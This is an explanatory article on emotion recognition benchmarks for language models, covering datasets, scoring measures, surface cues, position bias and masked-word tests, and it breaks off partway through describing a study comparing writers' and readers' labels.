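# Emotion recognition in language model benchmarks: pattern matching or reasoning about mental states

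## Emotion benchmarks and the complaint against them

Emotion recognition is the task of assigning one or more emotion labels, such as anger or joy, to a text. It is finer-grained than sentiment analysis, which sorts texts into positive, negative and neutral. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I am furious about the delay", where the sentiment is negative and the emotion is anger. Researchers compare programs on this task using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with an answer key and a scoring rule. An emotion recognition benchmark is usually a label dataset, a collection of texts each paired with the emotion labels that count as correct.

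Many of these datasets are older than today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When researchers began testing such models on the old datasets, critics objected that a model could do well by matching words and stock situations to labels, without emotion reasoning. Emotion reasoning means inferring what someone feels from their situation and their goals, beliefs and expectations, or inferring those mental states from what they feel. The objection combines a claim about the datasets with a claim about the models. People often make both claims together, though evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

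### One comment, from annotation to score

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of the same name, made up of comments from the discussion site Reddit. One sample in the paper, "Guilty of doing this tbph" ("to be perfectly honest"), is labelled "remorse". Three annotators, all native English speakers from India, read each comment without seeing who wrote it or in which forum. They ticked every emotion on a list of 27 that they were reasonably confident the writer expressed, and "neutral" if they were certain of none. If no two agreed on any label, two more annotators joined. Before training a model, the team dropped any label that only one annotator had chosen. If two people had ticked remorse for the sample comment and the third embarrassment, only "remorse" would have remained.

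The GoEmotions team fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, by training it further on 80% of the labelled comments, and held back 10% for the final test. For each test comment, the model produces 28 numbers, one per label, and its answer is every label whose number is high enough. With a large language model, the tester can skip fine-tuning, put the comment and the list of labels into a prompt, and read the label off the reply. If the key is "remorse", the answer "remorse" matches it, while "remorse, sadness" contains one hit and one false alarm.

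The simplest way to summarize such results is accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. Accuracy is misleading when most items have the same label. If 90 of 100 comments are neutral and 10 express remorse, a program that always answers "neutral" is 90% accurate but misses all 10 remorseful comments.

For that reason most papers report F1, which scores each label separately. Precision is the share of a model's "remorse" answers that are right, and recall is the share of remorseful comments that it labels "remorse". F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low unless both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "neutral" has an F1 of 0.95 on neutral and 0 on remorse, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. A second program that answers "remorse" 12 times and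 is right 8 times would have an accuracy of 94%, barely better, but a macro-F1 of 0.85.

On GoEmotions, the fine-tuned BERT reached an F1 of 0.66 for remorse and a macro-F1 of 0.46 over all 28 labels. Five years later, *Emo Pillars* (2025) reports 0.55 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. How low these scores look depends heavily on how finely the labels divide emotions. When Demszky and colleagues merged the 27 emotions into six broad ones and kept neutral separate, BERT's macro-F1 was 0.64.

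The choice of measure matters at least as much, because the same model can look competent or poor depending on which score is quoted. Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding*, had models decide whether a character in a short scenario felt each of eight emotions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model released by Meta in 2024, got 84% of the separate yes-or-no decisions right when it reasoned in writing first. It got all eight right for only 25% of the scenarios, and its macro-F1 was 0.47.

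The answer key also needs checking, usually by measuring how often annotators agree. Like accuracy, plain agreement can be high just because one label is common. Suppose two annotators each mark 80 of 100 comments neutral and 20 sad, and give the same label 84 times. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 68 comments (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more annotators. Values around 0.4 are common in emotion labelling.

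### The main label datasets

ISEAR, the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions, began as a psychology project that Klaus Scherer and Harald Wallbott directed in the 1990s. According to the University of Geneva's *Research Material* page, close to 3,000 respondents in 37 countries described situations in which they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. Language researchers use about 8,000 of these short reports, each with a single emotion label from the person who had the experience. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, one "joy" item describes going to a friend's wedding and meeting many old friends there. *Crowdsourcing and Validating* (2019) counts ISEAR among the resources for emotions that a reader has to infer from world knowledge, as one infers fear from a sentence about hearing a sinister sound. The wedding item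 fits that description, but a "shame" item in the same copy, about a left-handed child who smeared the ink at school, fits it less well because it ends with the words "I was ashamed."

SemEval-2018 Task 1 comes from a competition in which research teams ran their systems on the same tweets. The part that Demszky and colleagues describe has about 7,000 tweets, which crowd workers rated for how strongly each expresses anger, joy, sadness or fear.

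GoEmotions has 58,009 English Reddit comments, each 3 to 30 words long, counting punctuation marks as words. It has 27 emotion labels plus neutral. The admiration label is 30 times as frequent as the grief label, even after the team tried to balance the sample.

*DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017) collected 13,118 dialogues from websites where learners of English practise conversation. Three experts labelled every utterance with one of the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) or "other". Of the roughly 103,000 utterances, 83% are labelled "other" and only 174 are labelled fear. A program that always answered "other" would therefore be 83% accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.13. The experts' agreement was 78.9%. If that is plain agreement on the emotion labels, it is not much higher than the roughly 71% that random labelling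 in the same proportions would produce.

MELD consists of about 13,000 utterances from the television comedy *Friends*, labelled with Ekman's six emotions or neutral. In *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018), three annotators watched each clip and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Annotators who had only read the transcripts for an earlier set of labels for the same series reached 0.34. *Dynamic Fusion-Aware Graph Convolutional Neural Network for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) lists MELD as one of the two most common datasets for recognising emotion in conversation from text, sound and video. A model that gets only the text is at a disadvantage on some items. For example, the line "Great, now he is waving back" is labelled "disgust", which the annotators could gather from a frown and a flat voice.

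In a companion task, emotion-cause extraction, the model also marks the words in a text that state the cause of the emotion. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a test of emotional intelligence for language models, gives the example of someone who writes that they are getting married soon. The emotion is excitement, and the correct span is "getting married". This task seems closer to reasoning than labelling does, but it works only if the text states the cause. Suppose a man is distraught at losing a shirt because it was irreplaceable to him. If the reader has to infer the shirt's value from other details, no span states the reason for his distress, and a model that marks "lost a shirt" has identified the event but not why it mattered to him.

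### Appraisal and theory of mind

An event matters to a person because of how they evaluate it: whether it was fair, whether they expected it, whether they could control it, and whether it served or hurt something they wanted. Psychologists call this evaluation an appraisal, and appraisal theories hold that the emotion depends on it more than on the event. For example, two people lose the same job, and one thinks the dismissal unjust, blames the manager and is angry, while the other had been planning to leave anyway and is relieved. ISEAR was built to study appraisals. In *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal*, Scherer (1997) used 2,921 respondents' reports of how they appraised each remembered event to test whether particular appraisals go with particular emotions as his theory predicted, and how far the pattern holds across cultures. The Hugging Face copy includes only the event descriptions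 and their labels, without the appraisals, which would have been the obvious material for a test of emotion reasoning.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and to predict from them what those people will do or feel. The best-known test of it, the Sally–Anne task, dates from the 1980s. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. Emotions also depend on beliefs, since people can only appraise events as they believe them to be. In an example from Sabour and colleagues, a student has failed an exam, but the only friend who has seen the grade tells him that he passed with flying colours. The student will be excited, though anyone who attends to the failure and forgets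 what he believes will answer "disappointed".

### How pattern recognition became a complaint

The phrase behind the complaint is older than most of the datasets. In *Affective Computing*, an early and influential book on computers and emotion, Picard (1997) treated emotion recognition as "a pattern recognition problem". By patterns she mostly meant those in faces, voices, gestures and bodily signals such as heart rate. But the same chapter also defined recognising emotions as inferring a person's state from expressions and behaviour "and through reasoning about an emotion-generating situation", and Picard left models of that reasoning to the next chapter. Conference slides by Picard (2005) illustrated both routes with an example in which one can conclude that a woman is angry from her flared nostrils and tightened lips, or from knowing that Bob has just thwarted a goal that was important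 to her.

In text, both expressions of feeling ("Thank you so much") and descriptions of situations ("I broke up with my girlfriend") consist of words. A program that learns which words go with which labels can label both the same way, so we can't tell from its score whether it did anything like reasoning from the situation to the feeling.

In 2024, Sabour and colleagues criticized the treatment of emotion recognition as pattern recognition, a view for which they cite a later article by Picard. They write that when models choose the most likely label based on patterns in the training set, "no reasoning or understanding is involved or required". They name MELD, DailyDialog and GoEmotions as typical datasets, and the link between losing and sadness as a common pattern. In 2026, Kotaprolu and colleagues similarly asked whether language models understand emotions or reproduce the linguistic patterns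 that go with emotional language. Picard's 1997 definition included reasoning about the situation, so the complaint applies better to the datasets than to her.

A surface cue is a feature of the wording, layout or stock situation that correlates with a label. A shortcut is a rule based on such cues that scores well on a dataset but fails on examples where the cue doesn't predict the right answer. The complaint has three premises.

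1. A model can answer most items in the label datasets from surface cues.
2. Answering from cues takes no inference about anyone's mental state.
3. If a model can pass a test without having an ability, the test does not measure that ability.

It follows that a high score on a label dataset does not show emotion reasoning.

Only the first premise can be checked by counting, and its force depends on how many items "most" means. If cues settle 70% of the items in a dataset with seven equally common labels, a model that uses only those cues gets that 70% right, plus one in seven of the rest by guessing, for a total of about 74%. A score of 74% would therefore be no evidence that a model does more than match cues. A score of 95% would need another explanation, which might be reasoning or earlier exposure to the test items. Some cues certainly exist, such as "thanks" for gratitude in GoEmotions,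 but a few striking words don't establish what percentage of items cues settle.

The second premise is safe for words that name or directly express the emotion, but less so for stock situations. The general association between losing things and sadness reflects something true about what people care about, and humans rely on it too. Whether applying it counts as inferring a mental state depends on how strictly one defines inference. The GoEmotions definitions add a complication because some of them explicitly mention mental states. Disappointment, for example, is displeasure at the "nonfulfillment of one's hopes or expectations". An annotator who takes that literally has to think about what the writer hoped for, but a model can label the comment without doing so if it contains the word "disappointing".

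The third premise is too strong. A child who has memorised the times tables can pass a quiz on them by reciting, but the same quiz is a reasonable test of multiplication for children who haven't memorised them. A test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure, therefore depends on who takes it and how else they could pass. The complaint can be made with a weaker premise, that if cues alone would earn a certain score, that score by itself is poor evidence of reasoning. This premise is enough if the conclusion is read as a claim about the evidence, which leaves open whether the model reasons.

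### What a dataset allows and what a model does

The further claim, that language models do answer from cues, needs separate support. The sentence from Sabour and colleagues contains both claims, in the words "involved" and "required". Whether a dataset requires reasoning depends only on its items, so showing that it requires none would not establish whether GPT-4 or any other model reasons when it answers them.

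Their description fits some programs better than others. A fine-tuned BERT has learned from tens of thousands of GoEmotions comments which words go with which labels, so its answers come almost literally from "patterns in the training set". Its results also suggest this, with the highest F1 scores on gratitude (0.86), amusement (0.80) and love (0.78), which people tend to express in a few telltale words. This evidence is not clear-cut, though, because BERT's worst labels, including grief, were also the rarest in the training data. A large language model that gets only a prompt has not been fine-tuned on the dataset's examples. It has probably learned the same associations elsewhere, but its training data also includes many stories in which people's feelings depend on what they want and know. One cannot tell from a comment which of these the model used to label it.

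Two models could both answer "sad" to the sentence about breaking up with a girlfriend, but for different reasons. One has a fixed link from break-ups to sadness, while the other infers that the writer probably wanted the relationship to last and is therefore sad. More items of the same kind would not distinguish them, because both models would keep matching the answer key. If the sentence added that he had wanted to end things for months and had finally found the courage, the first model would still answer "sad", but the second could infer that he was relieved. Distinguishing the models therefore requires items where the cue and the right answer diverge. The five datasets were not designed to include such items. They collect what people happened to say on Reddit and Twitter, in a survey, in a sitcom and in English lessons, where break-ups are usually sad.

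Sabour and colleagues also claim that language models still rely on frequent patterns. They base this on the mistakes that models from 2023 made on questions the team had written to go against common associations. Those mistakes are the right kind of evidence for the claim, but they are only about particular models from that year. The models could have answered the questions correctly no matter how many GoEmotions items a word list can answer.

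## Surface cues in emotion-label datasets

A feature of a text counts here as a surface cue for a label if the label is more common among items with that feature than in the whole dataset. With four equally common labels, "furious" is a cue for anger if more than 25% of the items containing it are labeled anger. The figure might well be 95%, so a cue can be strong evidence. A simple program can test whether surface cues are enough to label most items in a dataset. If it is given only a list of the words in each text and still usually chooses the right label, most of the items require nothing more.

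The rule "answer anger whenever the text contains 'furious'" is a shortcut only if it also fails on texts that contain the word but where anger is the wrong answer, so a high score on the dataset isn't enough to show that a rule is a shortcut.

A researcher can easily delete emotion words, such as "furious" or "grateful", and emoji and punctuation that express a feeling without naming it, such as a crying face or a row of exclamation marks. Stock situations are harder to remove. *IEST* (Klinger, De Clercq and colleagues, 2018) quotes a report from ISEAR, "when my child was born", which has no emotion word, although "child" and "born" arguably have positive associations. Deleting the birth would delete what a reader has to understand. Position in the text can also be a cue, mainly when a model has to find the cause of an emotion and the cause usually appears in the same place.

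### How cues affect a score

Suppose a dataset has 100 items with four equally likely labels, and 80 of the items contain a word that names the right emotion. A rule that looks up emotion words and guesses when it finds none gets those 80 right, plus about 5 of the other 20, for a score of about 85. A model that gets the same 80 right and half of the other 20 scores 90. The overall scores differ by only about 5 points, but on the 20 items without such a word, the model is right 50% of the time and the rule about 25%.

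If the model and the rule both get every item with the word right, the gap between their overall scores equals their gap on the remaining items multiplied by those items' share of the dataset, here 25 × 0.2. The overall gap therefore shrinks as the share of easy items grows. If 95 of the 100 items contained the word, even a perfect model would lead the rule by less than 4 points. Because two models with nearly the same overall score can differ a lot on the items without the word, which are the ones that matter for the complaint, results on those items should be reported separately.

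### Guessing a missing emotion word

For a competition called the Implicit Emotions Shared Task, Klinger and colleagues replaced the most obvious cue in each tweet, the emotion word, with a placeholder. They chose tweets in which a word such as "angry" or "happy" came directly before "that", "because" or "when", so that the tweet probably went on to mention the cause. Thirty teams built systems to guess which of six emotions the missing word belonged to. In one tweet, the missing word describes what it's like "when you feel like you are invisible to others", and the answer is sadness. The teams had about 153,000 labelled tweets for training, and the organisers scored the systems on another 28,757.

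The best system reached a macro-F1 of 71%. The organisers' baseline, which used only the presence of words and pairs of adjacent words and ignored emoji and punctuation, reached 60%. Random guessing would get about 17%, so the tweets still contained plenty of other cues after the emotion word was deleted. The organisers also had at least three crowd workers label each of 900 tweets, and the workers' macro-F1 was 45%.

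The answer key records which emotion word the writer typed, which isn't always the best description of the feeling, so even a machine lead of that size doesn't necessarily show a better understanding of people. For example, crowd workers made 627 guesses about tweets with a missing disgust word, and they chose anger 195 times and disgust only 92 times. The best system recovered 70% of the disgust tweets. Klinger and colleagues note that writers often use disgust words as a strong expression of some other negative emotion. If someone is angry and types "disgusted", a reader who answers "anger" may have understood the writer perfectly but still gets the item wrong.

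The organisers suspect that the systems used the small grammatical words around the gap. This is plausible because the only anger words among the organisers' search terms were "angry" and "furious", and hardly anyone writes "it's angry that" or "it's furious that", whereas "it's disgusting that" and "it's surprising that" are common. A system trained on 153,000 tweets can learn to rule out anger in such a frame without understanding the event described, while the crowd workers had no such training.

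Accuracy on the three connecting words supports the same conclusion. People did best on tweets with "because" (51%) and worst on those with "that" (41%). On the same 900 tweets, the word-counting baseline scored 50% with "because" and 60% with "that". The baseline and people were therefore about equally accurate when the writer explicitly gave a reason, and the baseline was more accurate only on the other tweets. Across all 900, the baseline got about 54% right and people 47%, a smaller gap than between the two headline scores.

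The winning entry also fits this reading. *Amobee at IEST 2018* (Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich, 2018) describes training a language model on tweets and using it to classify emotions by computing how probable each emotion's words were in the gap. That is a good way to predict a missing word. It may involve some knowledge of what makes people sad, but we can't tell from the score how much.

Some cues came from how the organisers built the dataset. Their search for "happy because" also matched "unhappy because", so some tweets had "un" before the gap and "joy" as the label. All the systems matched the label on several of these tweets because they had learned to associate "un" with joy, even though the people who wrote them were unhappy.

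Other items seem to require inference. In one tweet, a stepmother comes home from work and sees that the boys haven't gone to Austin with the writer. Klinger and colleagues think she is probably happy because the boys are at home, though anger or disappointment would be a reasonable first guess. Inferring that she is happy requires considering what she wanted. A system that scores 71% may solve some items of this kind, but they would have to be scored separately to find out.

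### Which parts of a sentence classifiers use

Researchers can also hide different parts of a sentence in turn, rather than removing a single word. Oberländer, Reich and Klinger (2020) did this in *Experiencers, Stimuli, or Targets*, using five datasets in which annotators had marked at least some of these parts. In their example, "John hates cars because they pollute the environment", John is the experiencer, "hates" expresses the emotion, "cars" is its target and "pollute the environment" is the stimulus, or cause. They trained two kinds of classifier, RoBERTa and an older bi-LSTM network, on full texts, texts with one part hidden, and one part alone.

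The clearest result comes from Emotion-Stimulus, a dataset built around emotion words. RoBERTa's macro-F1 was 98% on the full sentences, 99% with the cause of the emotion removed, and 5% on the cause alone. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on this dataset without any information about what happened. The bi-LSTM showed the same pattern, with 90% on the full sentences, 90% without the cause and 18% on the cause alone.

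Results on the other datasets are less clear. Hiding the words that express the emotion reduced RoBERTa's score from 66% to 5% on passages from fiction, but only from 34% to 30% on tweets about an American election. Some of the very low scores probably reflect failed training. On a second set of fiction, hiding the words that describe the cause reduced RoBERTa's score from 68% to 7%, about the score from giving every text the same label, while the weaker bi-LSTM improved from 39% to 48%. If the remaining words were enough for the bi-LSTM, missing information alone can't explain RoBERTa's drop.

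Hiding who felt the emotion raised the bi-LSTM's score on news headlines from 12% to 15%, perhaps because the model had learned to associate particular people with particular emotions. RoBERTa showed no such gain. Oberländer and colleagues conclude that the emotional expression and the cause matter most for classification, but how much each matters depends on the dataset. Emotion-Stimulus is the only one of the five datasets where the cause is clearly unnecessary.

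### Causes that stand next to the emotion

Emotion-cause extraction was supposed to require deeper understanding than labelling emotions. The standard benchmark consists of 2,105 short passages from Chinese city news, divided into clauses. In one, Fu Zhang drives Jing Xia to buy what she needs for college, "which really made her touched". The model is given the clause that contains the emotion and has to find the cause, which here is in the clause just before it.

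*An Experimental Study of The Effects of Position Bias* (Ding and Kejriwal, 2020) found 54% of emotion causes in the clause immediately before the emotion and another 24% in the same clause as the emotion. Ding and Kejriwal then tested a method that used only these frequencies and ignored the text. Its F1 was 54%, close to the 56% of the best older system in their comparison. They describe the method as drawing positions at random in the observed proportions, but that should be right only about 37% of the time. A score of 54% would be expected from always choosing the clause before the emotion. That rule also ignores the text, so the result still shows that position alone can nearly match the older system.

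Next, Ding and Kejriwal removed passages until the four most common positions were about equally frequent, and evaluated three neural networks that used position as an input.

| Method | F1, original benchmark | F1, balanced positions |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 54.3 | 24.0 |
| PAE | 68.4 | 38.5 |
| PAE-DGL | 72.1 | 41.0 |
| RTHN | 76.2 | 54.5 |

All three networks lost more than 20 points on the balanced set, but they scored between 97 and 98 when every cause was in the clause before the emotion. They evidently relied heavily on position, but not exclusively, because each still beat the position-only method on the balanced set, RTHN by 30 points. Balancing also shrank the dataset to 779 passages, which would explain part of the drop if the networks trained on fewer examples.

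*Position Bias Mitigation* (Yan, Gui and colleagues, 2021) avoided that problem by training on the original passages and altering only the test passages. The team swapped the clause in the position most likely to hold the cause with a clause that seemed least related to the emotion. The F1 scores of three existing systems fell by 23% to 32% of their original values. RTHN, for example, went from 77 to between 58 and 60, depending on which system helped choose the clauses. The F1 score of the team's own model, which also used a database of common-sense links such as the one between arguments and anger, fell by 17%.

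Moving clauses can put effects before causes and make a story read oddly, so losing the position cue may not explain the whole drop. But both experiments support the same conclusion, and their methods have different weaknesses. *Multi-Granularity Semantic Aware Graph Model for Reducing Position Bias* (2022) then divided the test passages by the distance between emotion and cause and evaluated systems on each group, which is the remedy from the 100-item example.

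This bias is specific to the Chinese benchmark, so causes may be harder to find in other datasets. Ding and Kejriwal trace it partly to news writing, which uses phrases like "after hearing about" to introduce the cause just before the reaction. Yan and colleagues mention a newer dataset in which only 25% to 27% of causes come immediately before the emotion.

### Tests on large language models

The classifiers in these experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and were trained on labelled examples from the dataset in question. Their results show what a classifier can achieve with surface cues, which supports the premise about datasets, but they are dated as evidence about models. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) raises the same worry about newer models, which may be "merely using emotional words" when they predict an emotion.

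Few studies have tested that worry directly. Some researchers have removed emotion words from texts given to large language models. Tests that replace the emotion word in a dataset item with a different one, or make it contradict the rest of the text, are hard to find, and none seems to cover the leading models of late 2026. Two other kinds of test use new material to address related questions: scenarios that Sabour and colleagues wrote to go against common associations, and minimal pairs that change one fact about what a person wants or believes.

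The closest successor to the 2018 competition is EXPRESS, a dataset of about 33,700 Reddit posts. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) searched for phrases like "I feel" followed by an emotion word, hid the word and asked 14 models to supply it. There were 251 different words to recover. GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, produced the exact word 31.3% of the time. RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model from 2019, did so 31.8% of the time. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering made practically no difference.

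RoBERTa was trained to fill in blanks, which suits it to this format, and the tie suggests that the task again rewards predicting the word as much as understanding the person. Near-synonyms also count as errors, such as "grateful" when the writer had put "thankful". Shu and colleagues therefore took 213 posts where GPT-4o's answer and the writer's word differed even in the basic emotions people associate with them, and had three experts choose between the two words without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word 97 times and the writer's 89 times, but agreement among them was low. The model misses the exact word two times in three, but it evidently misjudges the feeling less often.

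The masking also left cues in the text. In one post that Shu and colleagues print, the hidden word is "afraid", but the writer later says "now am scared". In another, the hidden words include "depressed", but the text still mentions "my depression". A reader can fill these gaps without thinking about the writer's situation.

Writing new texts without emotion words is cleaner than removing the words from existing texts. For *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) wrote 192 short stories, each meant to convey one of eight emotions through events alone. In one, a man finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed the withdrawals. Each story has a neutral twin with the same people and objects. In the twin of this one, the fund has grown and the brother only co-signed the account. A small classifier trained on GoEmotions identified the intended emotion in 5.2% of the stories,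 compared with 82.5% of texts from another dataset that contain emotion words.

This large gap suggests that a small model trained on GoEmotions learns to rely largely on such words. That reliance is probably weaker than the gap implies, because the two sets of texts come from different sources and differ in more than their emotion words. One of Keeman's eight emotions, vigilance, also isn't among the GoEmotions labels.

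Keeman (2026) found a very different result for language models in *Whether, Not Which*. The study used an earlier set of 96 such stories and examined the internal states of six small models from 2024, versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Probes, simple classifiers that read these internal states, separated the emotional stories from their neutral twins perfectly in all six models. They were slightly worse at telling the eight emotions apart without emotion words, by 5% to 7% in the smallest models and 1% to 2% in the larger ones. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to answer. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models recognise only emotion words.

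Leaving out emotion words doesn't rule out other cues. One such story has a kitchen table set for two, with cold coffee, an untouched plate, a man's photo and a small urn. That is as much a stock situation as a break-up, and a learned association between urns and grief would be enough to identify the emotion. Yeo and Jaidka found a similar problem in stories they had written with as few emotion words as possible. Gemma 7B gave high ratings for anger whenever a story described the outcome as unfair to the character, whatever the outcome was. Unfairness does tend to make people angry, but the word "unfair" can also become a cue once the emotion words are gone.

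For newer models the evidence is less direct. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) compares apparent emotions with hidden ones, which a person doesn't openly express. On the Chinese items, GPT-5's score fell from 66.9 for apparent emotions to 57.6 for hidden ones, and Claude's fell from 67.0 to 48.2. The drop could mean that the models depend on open expression, or simply that hidden emotions are harder to identify. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered "grievance" and the key was "aversion/dissatisfaction", though people could reasonably disagree about the answer.

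Any future test that alters the emotion words in a text will need a control, because the alteration itself may lower a model's accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a typing error into one word in ten in questions unrelated to emotion. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 91% to 82% when it answered directly, and from about the same starting point to 76% when it reasoned first. A fair test would make the same kind of change to an equal number of neutral words and compare the two drops in accuracy.

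### When a cue becomes a shortcut

The main objection to this criticism is that "I am furious" is excellent evidence of anger. Someone who heard a friend say it would not judge emotions better by waiting until they had worked out the friend's goals and beliefs. Using a cue is not in itself a fault, and a model that ignored emotion words would be worse at recognizing emotions.

The objection seems right, and it limits what one can learn from deleting words. If someone removes "furious" from "I was furious when he called", reasoning can't recover the emotion, because people can also be delighted or frightened when someone calls. Even a perfect reasoner's score would fall, so a drop after masking shows only that the word was informative. To show that a model uses the word as a shortcut, one needs to find that it still follows the word in texts that give enough other information to override it.

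Negation is the simplest case. A rule that looks up single words will label "I'm not angry, just tired" as anger. A model that also uses pairs of adjacent words can learn that "not angry" doesn't indicate anger, as the baseline in the 2018 competition could have done. It would then label the sentence correctly without reasoning about the writer's state of mind. "I can't say that I was ever really angry with him" is harder for such a model because the negation is further from "angry". People who deny being angry are sometimes angry, so the right label may depend on what else they write.

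Sarcasm requires more knowledge. In "They've lost my suitcase again, I'm thrilled", the word "thrilled" suggests joy, but a reader rejects that interpretation because people generally want their luggage back. A model that answers "joy" is using the emotion word as a shortcut. Answering "anger" avoids that shortcut, but a model could do so through a learned association between lost luggage and annoyance. Sarcastic items can therefore reveal that a model relies too much on emotion words, but a correct answer doesn't establish that it reasoned about what the writer wanted.

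When a writer reports someone else's feelings, an emotion word can be accurate without describing the writer. "My sister was furious that I'd missed her party, but I'd had a lovely evening at home" is good evidence of the sister's anger, not the writer's. Shu and colleagues therefore hid only words that seemed to describe the writer's own feelings when they built EXPRESS. The correct answer also depends on whose emotion is being labeled. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) had annotators judge what the person tweeting was likely to feel, even if the tweet was sarcastic or conveyed someone else's emotions. In the 2018 competition, the label for the tweet about the boys and Austin is the stepmother's emotion, so a model that correctly identified how the writer felt about the trip could be marked wrong.

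## Whose emotion the label records

The answer key of an emotion dataset can record what the writer felt, what a reader thinks the writer felt, or how people usually react to the event described. These are often the same, but when they differ, a model can match the key and still be wrong about what the writer felt.

A first-person label comes from the person who had the experience or wrote the text, as in ISEAR. GoEmotions and MELD have third-person labels, from annotators who only read the comment or watched the clip. The man in Keeman's story about the empty college fund is fictional, so its label is instead a claim about what most people would feel. Test answer keys based on consensus or a psychological theory are also claims of this kind.

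Suppose 100 parents each post the sentence "My youngest moved out today." Seventy of them are sad and 30 are relieved. Readers who know nothing else will mostly choose sadness, so a third-person answer key would probably have "sadness" for all 100 posts. A model that always answers "sadness" then scores 100%, although it is wrong about 30 parents. A model that could identify the relieved parents, perhaps from their earlier posts, would label all 100 correctly but score only 70%.

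With first-person labels, the model that always answers "sadness" scores 70%. This score better reflects how often the model is right about people. But because nobody could do better from that sentence alone, the model's 30 errors don't show whether it can reason.

Third-person labels are still the right answer key for some purposes, such as predicting how a message will come across to readers. Those readers may reason carefully about the writer's situation before they choose a label. GoEmotions also asked annotators which emotions the writer expressed, which isn't quite the same as what the writer felt. For example, a polite "thank you so much" expresses gratitude whether or not the writer is grateful.

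First-person labels can also be skewed towards typical reactions. Respondents to the ISEAR survey were given an emotion and asked to describe a time they had felt it. Someone asked about sadness will probably recall a clear case, such as a death, rather than a wedding that made them sad for complicated reasons. If so, a model that only matches each event to its usual reaction would do well on ISEAR, even though every label comes from the person who felt the emotion.

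### Agreement and errors in GoEmotions

At least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of GoEmotions comments, and at least three agreed for 31%. The 94% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a single shared label counted as agreement and any comment without one went to two more annotators.

Demszky and colleagues found that annotators agreed most on gratitude, admiration and amusement, and least on grief and nervousness. Agreement tended to be higher for emotions with telltale words, such as "thanks" or "lol". Comments without obvious cues are the most informative about whether a model is reasoning, but their labels are probably also the least reliable. When a model's answer differs from one of these labels, the label may be wrong.

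The usual test also leaves out many of the hardest comments. Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one annotator had chosen, which left about 4,000 comments with no label, and they excluded these from both the training and test data. They still released the comments because they saw "particular value" in such ambiguous cases.

There seems to be no scholarly estimate of how many GoEmotions labels are wrong. What counts as wrong depends on whether the labels are meant to record readers' impressions or writers' feelings. If they record readers' impressions, errors occur when annotators make careless mistakes or misunderstand idioms. Only the writers, who were never asked, could correct labels meant to record their own feelings.

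Academic audits have instead used language models to find doubtful items. *Context Unlocks Emotions* (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to sort GoEmotions comments by whether they gave enough context, then had a model write the missing context for 1,000 that didn't. The added context may make a comment easier to label, but it is invented and may not match the writer's real situation.

*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) describes a way to check labels in subjective tasks such as emotion recognition. A model receives a prompt whose examples include a text with its label, and then has to label the same text again. Because the model could easily copy the label, a different answer suggests that the original fits badly, and the method replaces it with the model's answer. This may well remove careless mistakes, but it also shifts the labels towards whatever the model associates with the text, which would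 make the corrected dataset a poor test of whether models rely on associations.

Even a carefully checked label means something slightly different in each dataset. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained RoBERTa with a separate output for each of three datasets and compared the outputs on the same texts. Of 2,765 social media texts, the output trained on BRIGHTER marked 71% as fearful, while the one trained on GoEmotions marked 8%. GoEmotions' separate "nervousness" label explains little of this difference, which hardly shrank when nervousness was added to fear.

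The two outputs nevertheless ranked the texts from least to most fearful in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. They differed mainly in how much fear a text needed to get the label. For surprise, however, the outputs trained on BRIGHTER and on XED, a dataset of film subtitles, had a correlation of only 0.33 on the BRIGHTER texts, so they differed even on which texts showed surprise.

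A fine-tuned model can learn such conventions from thousands of examples, but a large language model that gets only a list of labels has to guess them. In one of Öhman and Koufakou's tests, a classifier trained on XED had an F1 of 0.02 on BRIGHTER. It reached 0.56 when they reset its cut-off for each label using a small set of BRIGHTER texts, compared with 0.70 for a classifier trained on BRIGHTER. Most of the original failure therefore came from unsuitable cut-offs rather than from misunderstanding the texts, and some low scores for prompted language models may have a similar cause.

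### Writers compared with readers and models

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests how well outsiders recover the writer's own label. In the study, 123 social media users in the United States supplied 729 posts they had written and labelled them with the GoEmotions categories. Six other people then labelled each post. Three matched the writer in age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled every post. The team combined the labels within each group by majority vote.
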